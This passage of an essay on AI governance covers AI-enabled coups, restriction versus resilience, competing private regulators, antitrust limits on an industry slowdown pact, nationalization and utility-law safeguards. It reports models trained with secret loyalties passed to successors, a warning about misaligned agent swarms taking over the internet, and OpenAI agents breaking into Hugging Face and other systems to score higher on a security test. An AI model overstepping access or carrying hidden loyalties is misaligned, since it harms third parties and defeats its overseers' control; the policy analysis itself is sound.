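They described three ways this could happen. The first is open loyalty, where a head of state might replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey him personally. The second is secret loyalty, where a few people at a developer train a model to serve them while it appears to serve everyone. If that model helped build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on. The third is exclusive access, where a small group that alone controlled the best AI for hacking, weapons design and strategy could outmatch institutions that had only older models.

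Replacing officials with AI can make it much less likely that anyone refuses to carry out an illegal plan. Suppose the plan needs 500 officials, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of refusing and raising the alarm. The chance that all of them comply is less than 1 percent (0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007). If AI cuts the number of people needed to ten, that chance rises to about 90 percent. Adding 500 copies of one model would not restore the check, because identical copies would probably all obey or all refuse, much as AT&T's 114 switches all had the same flaw.

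The argument applies to AI that outperforms the best human experts in the relevant fields, and it is weaker where machines still need people. A robot army would take years to build, and many people would notice. Replacing analysts and officials requires only software, so that danger could come sooner. A coup would still have to overcome courts, rival agencies and public resistance, though a group with much better AI might mislead or outmaneuver them.

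Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommended rules against using AI for coups, audits for secret loyalties, and sharing powerful capabilities among several independent groups. The last measure conflicts with having a single project. It also complicates the usual security advice to give as few people as possible access to a dangerous model.

### Does restriction make society brittle?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject that security advice as a general policy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that limiting powerful AI to a few trusted organizations would make society more brittle. As the knowledge needed to build a given model spreads and the cost falls, a government would need increasingly intrusive measures to enforce the limits. Everyone would also depend on a handful of suppliers, whose failures would affect more people.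 And a society that relied on keeping AI away from attackers would have less reason to prepare for them, so one stolen model could do great damage.

Narayanan and Kapoor preferred resilience, which means strengthening the things attackers might target and making recovery easier. For example, wider access to AI lets more programmers find and fix flaws in their own software.

Their case depends on their expectation that AI would spread through the economy over decades, leaving time to learn from small failures. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns that a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. If he is even roughly right, defenders can't rely on gradual learning.

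However, temporarily restricting access to a model can improve resilience. Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start, which makes sense if access widens once they have fixed their systems. A permanent restriction would keep the number of suppliers small, and it would fail badly if someone stole the model.

### Regulators that compete

Rule-making could also be less centralized. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that the government authorize several private regulators and let AI developers choose among them. Developers that joined would have to meet a higher standard of care than the law otherwise requires. In return, they would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models. Developers that stayed out would remain subject to ordinary law.

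If one regulator relied on surprise inspections and another on continuous monitoring, developers and the government could compare how many problems each caught and at what cost. A single agency would have to guess which method was better. Ball also thinks that a central regulator would adapt too slowly and that absolute control over AI is neither achievable nor clearly desirable. He would still regulate whole companies rather than individual models, partly because the companies' services are becoming a kind of digital infrastructure that needs constant attention.

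The obvious objection is that developers would choose the most lenient regulator. A regulator paid by the companies it certifies loses income when it is strict, as credit-rating agencies would have before 2008. Ball anticipates this "race to the bottom" and would have the government oversee the private regulators. That oversight has to penalize developers as well as regulators. If the government closed a lax regulator but let its customers keep their legal protection, developers would still have a strong reason to choose lax regulators.

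The legal protection is controversial. Amodei wants regulation in addition to lawsuits, and says that complying with AI legislation should not shield companies from liability (quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). His approach would leave courts as a check on lenient regulators, but it would also remove the main reward that Ball offers for joining.

Ball also suggests that a private regulator in his plan could act as an intermediary for sharing safety research. Developers would benefit from sharing it, but he warns that direct exchanges between competitors could break antitrust law. By September 2026, the leading companies wanted to go beyond sharing research and discuss how fast to develop AI.

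### May rivals agree to slow down?

Support for a slowdown had been growing inside the companies. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers asked the U.S. government to help build the tools for one in case it became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI's agents had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and other companies while trying to score higher on a security test. Altman said the breach made OpenAI pause its training (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

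Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally governments would negotiate with authoritarian countries. He conceded that some useful coordination was "legally challenging, and will require government support". *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss safety. Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk wrote, "Dario is right."

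The legal difficulty comes from section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal whatever the reason. They judge many others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could treat a joint pause as a limit on output, and that the risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. A company that slows down on its own doesn't face this problem, because it makes no agreement.

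A safety motive may not legally protect an agreement to limit competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous structures. The Court held that an association could not defend a restraint by claiming that competition itself was harmful.

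Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on September 18, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of their products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on public statements rather than leaked documents, and that it calls the agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". After Amodei said certain conversations required a waiver, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs present this as proof that the companies knew the risk. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and publicly supporting a goal is not necessarily a binding agreement to pursue it.

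Officials were also suspicious of the request. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that it had grown into a "broad exemption" to permit a coordinated slowdown, and that the administration called it "moat-digging". Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both safety rules and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

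Critics of corporate power also objected to the request. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, call it "a ruse". They do not oppose all safety talks, and they propose a way to structure them until the federal government provides what they consider real leadership.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry supervise itself, even if Amodei is sincere. Bank supervisors who work inside banks are effective because the law puts them there and banks can be fined. Evaluators at an AI company would work beside far better-paid employees and might hope to join them. Karpf compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud the firm failed to stop. Anthropic's evaluators may publish what they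 find, which is some protection, but publication alone can't stop a training run.

AI companies could profit from agreeing to slow down. If the cost of developing a competitive model would otherwise rise from $1 billion to $3 billion, an agreement to hold spending steady for a year would save each company $2 billion, while customers would wait longer for better models. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a pact is motivated by safety or profit just by looking at who gains. The savings don't prove that the companies want a cartel, since they could also lose ground to developers outside the agreement.

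Whether the companies need a binding agreement depends on their incentives. If each would slow down once it knew the others had, they are like the airlines that would screen bags if they trusted each other to do so. Outside evaluators could provide that reassurance, and the companies might need little more than permission to compare reports. If each would rather race while the others slow down, they face the prisoner's dilemma in Axios' headline, and only penalties will keep them to the agreement. A voluntary pact would then probably fail even with an exemption.

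Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but thought official guidance could help. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. One noted that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. AT&T's campaign against the Hush-A-Phone would be an example.

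Companies may already have more freedom to cooperate on safety than the argument over a waiver implies. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, by the antitrust lawyer Miller, identifies several existing routes to joint safety work, which differ in how much protection and oversight they provide. Earlier, in March, Felstead (2026) suggested in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that agencies signal they would judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. This would cover shared tests for dangerous abilities much more easily than a shared limit on progress. Constantin notes that authorities in Europe stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004.

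The cleaner solution is for a legislature to set any speed limit. Companies would then be obeying a law rather than an agreement among themselves, and the limit would also bind competitors that had never joined the talks. Amodei moved in this direction in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law that would include audits, embedded evaluators, pacing, and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over the development of its successors. Such a law would centralize a decision that each company now makes for itself, but voters could see which legislators had made it and could replace them.

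### If the state took over

Some people would go beyond regulation and put frontier AI development under state control. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the U.S. government would start an AGI project before the end of the decade, because he thought no startup could manage such a technology safely. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project.

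Neither plan requires the government to own the companies. Aschenbrenner thought the relationship might resemble the Defense Department's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and the commission wanted long-term contracts for private developers. Full nationalization would transfer ownership, and usually operation and command as well. But even a government takeover can leave the same people in charge from day to day. In 1918 the U.S. government took control of the telephones and kept Vail as their manager.

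The best argument for public ownership is that it would remove investors' pressure to race. A company preparing to sell shares has a reason to release its next model quickly, while a public laboratory could wait. The laboratory could also send its profits to the treasury. But rivalry between countries would continue, and might intensify if officials saw the laboratory as a weapons program.

Nationalization would also remove a check that was useful in 2026. Anthropic publicly disputed the Fable 5 order, and neither it nor OpenAI announced the cryptography pause that the NSA had reportedly requested. Whether or not the companies were right, they could oppose the government in public. The head of a state laboratory would find it harder to do so, especially if the president could dismiss her. Private owners can abuse power too, though, and voters can't remove them.

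### What utility law can restrain

Utility law has dealt with powerful operators for more than a century, and several of its safeguards would help. Common carriage would stop an AI supplier from cutting off a newspaper or political party it disliked. It would also limit officials' power to choose a model's customers, as they did for two weeks with GPT-5.6. But an AI supplier should refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a biological weapon. A workable rule would let it refuse dangerous requests from anyone but forbid it to turn away lawful customers because of who they are.

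Separating the operator from the users also reduces temptation, as it does on the grid. The organization that ran a national AI system could be separate from the ministries that used it and the auditors who inspected it. The separation would have to cover daily operation as well as legal ownership, because a minister who could change the system's instructions by phoning the operator would still control it.

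Public hearings force an operator to explain itself. California's utilities commission got Waymo to disclose stoppages that the company had called a trade secret. Frontier AI is harder to discuss in public because publishing the results of a hacking test may help attackers. Judges or legislators with security clearance could review the secret material, though the public would then have to trust them.

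Courts can overturn an unlawful order, but the Hush-A-Phone's makers waited about a year for their ruling. That delay would be far too long if someone were using AI to seize power. A ruling also matters only if the people or machines meant to enforce it obey.

These safeguards mostly govern who gets the service, on what terms, and with what right of appeal, and were not designed to control its content. A telephone company carries conversations without composing them, but an AI developer influences every answer through training and instructions. If a developer offered everyone reliable access at the same price to a model that gave a slightly flattering account of the government, a utility commission that checked only prices, access and reliability would find nothing wrong.

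Publishing the instructions that developers give their models would expose some of this influence and let outsiders test whether the models follow them. It would not reveal a secret loyalty, because nobody would write one into a public document. Auditors would need to examine the training process and the model itself to find one, and would need enough independence to report what they found. Having several developers would also help, since users could notice when one model's answers differed from the others'. However, models from different companies already give similar answers, which makes that comparison less reliable.
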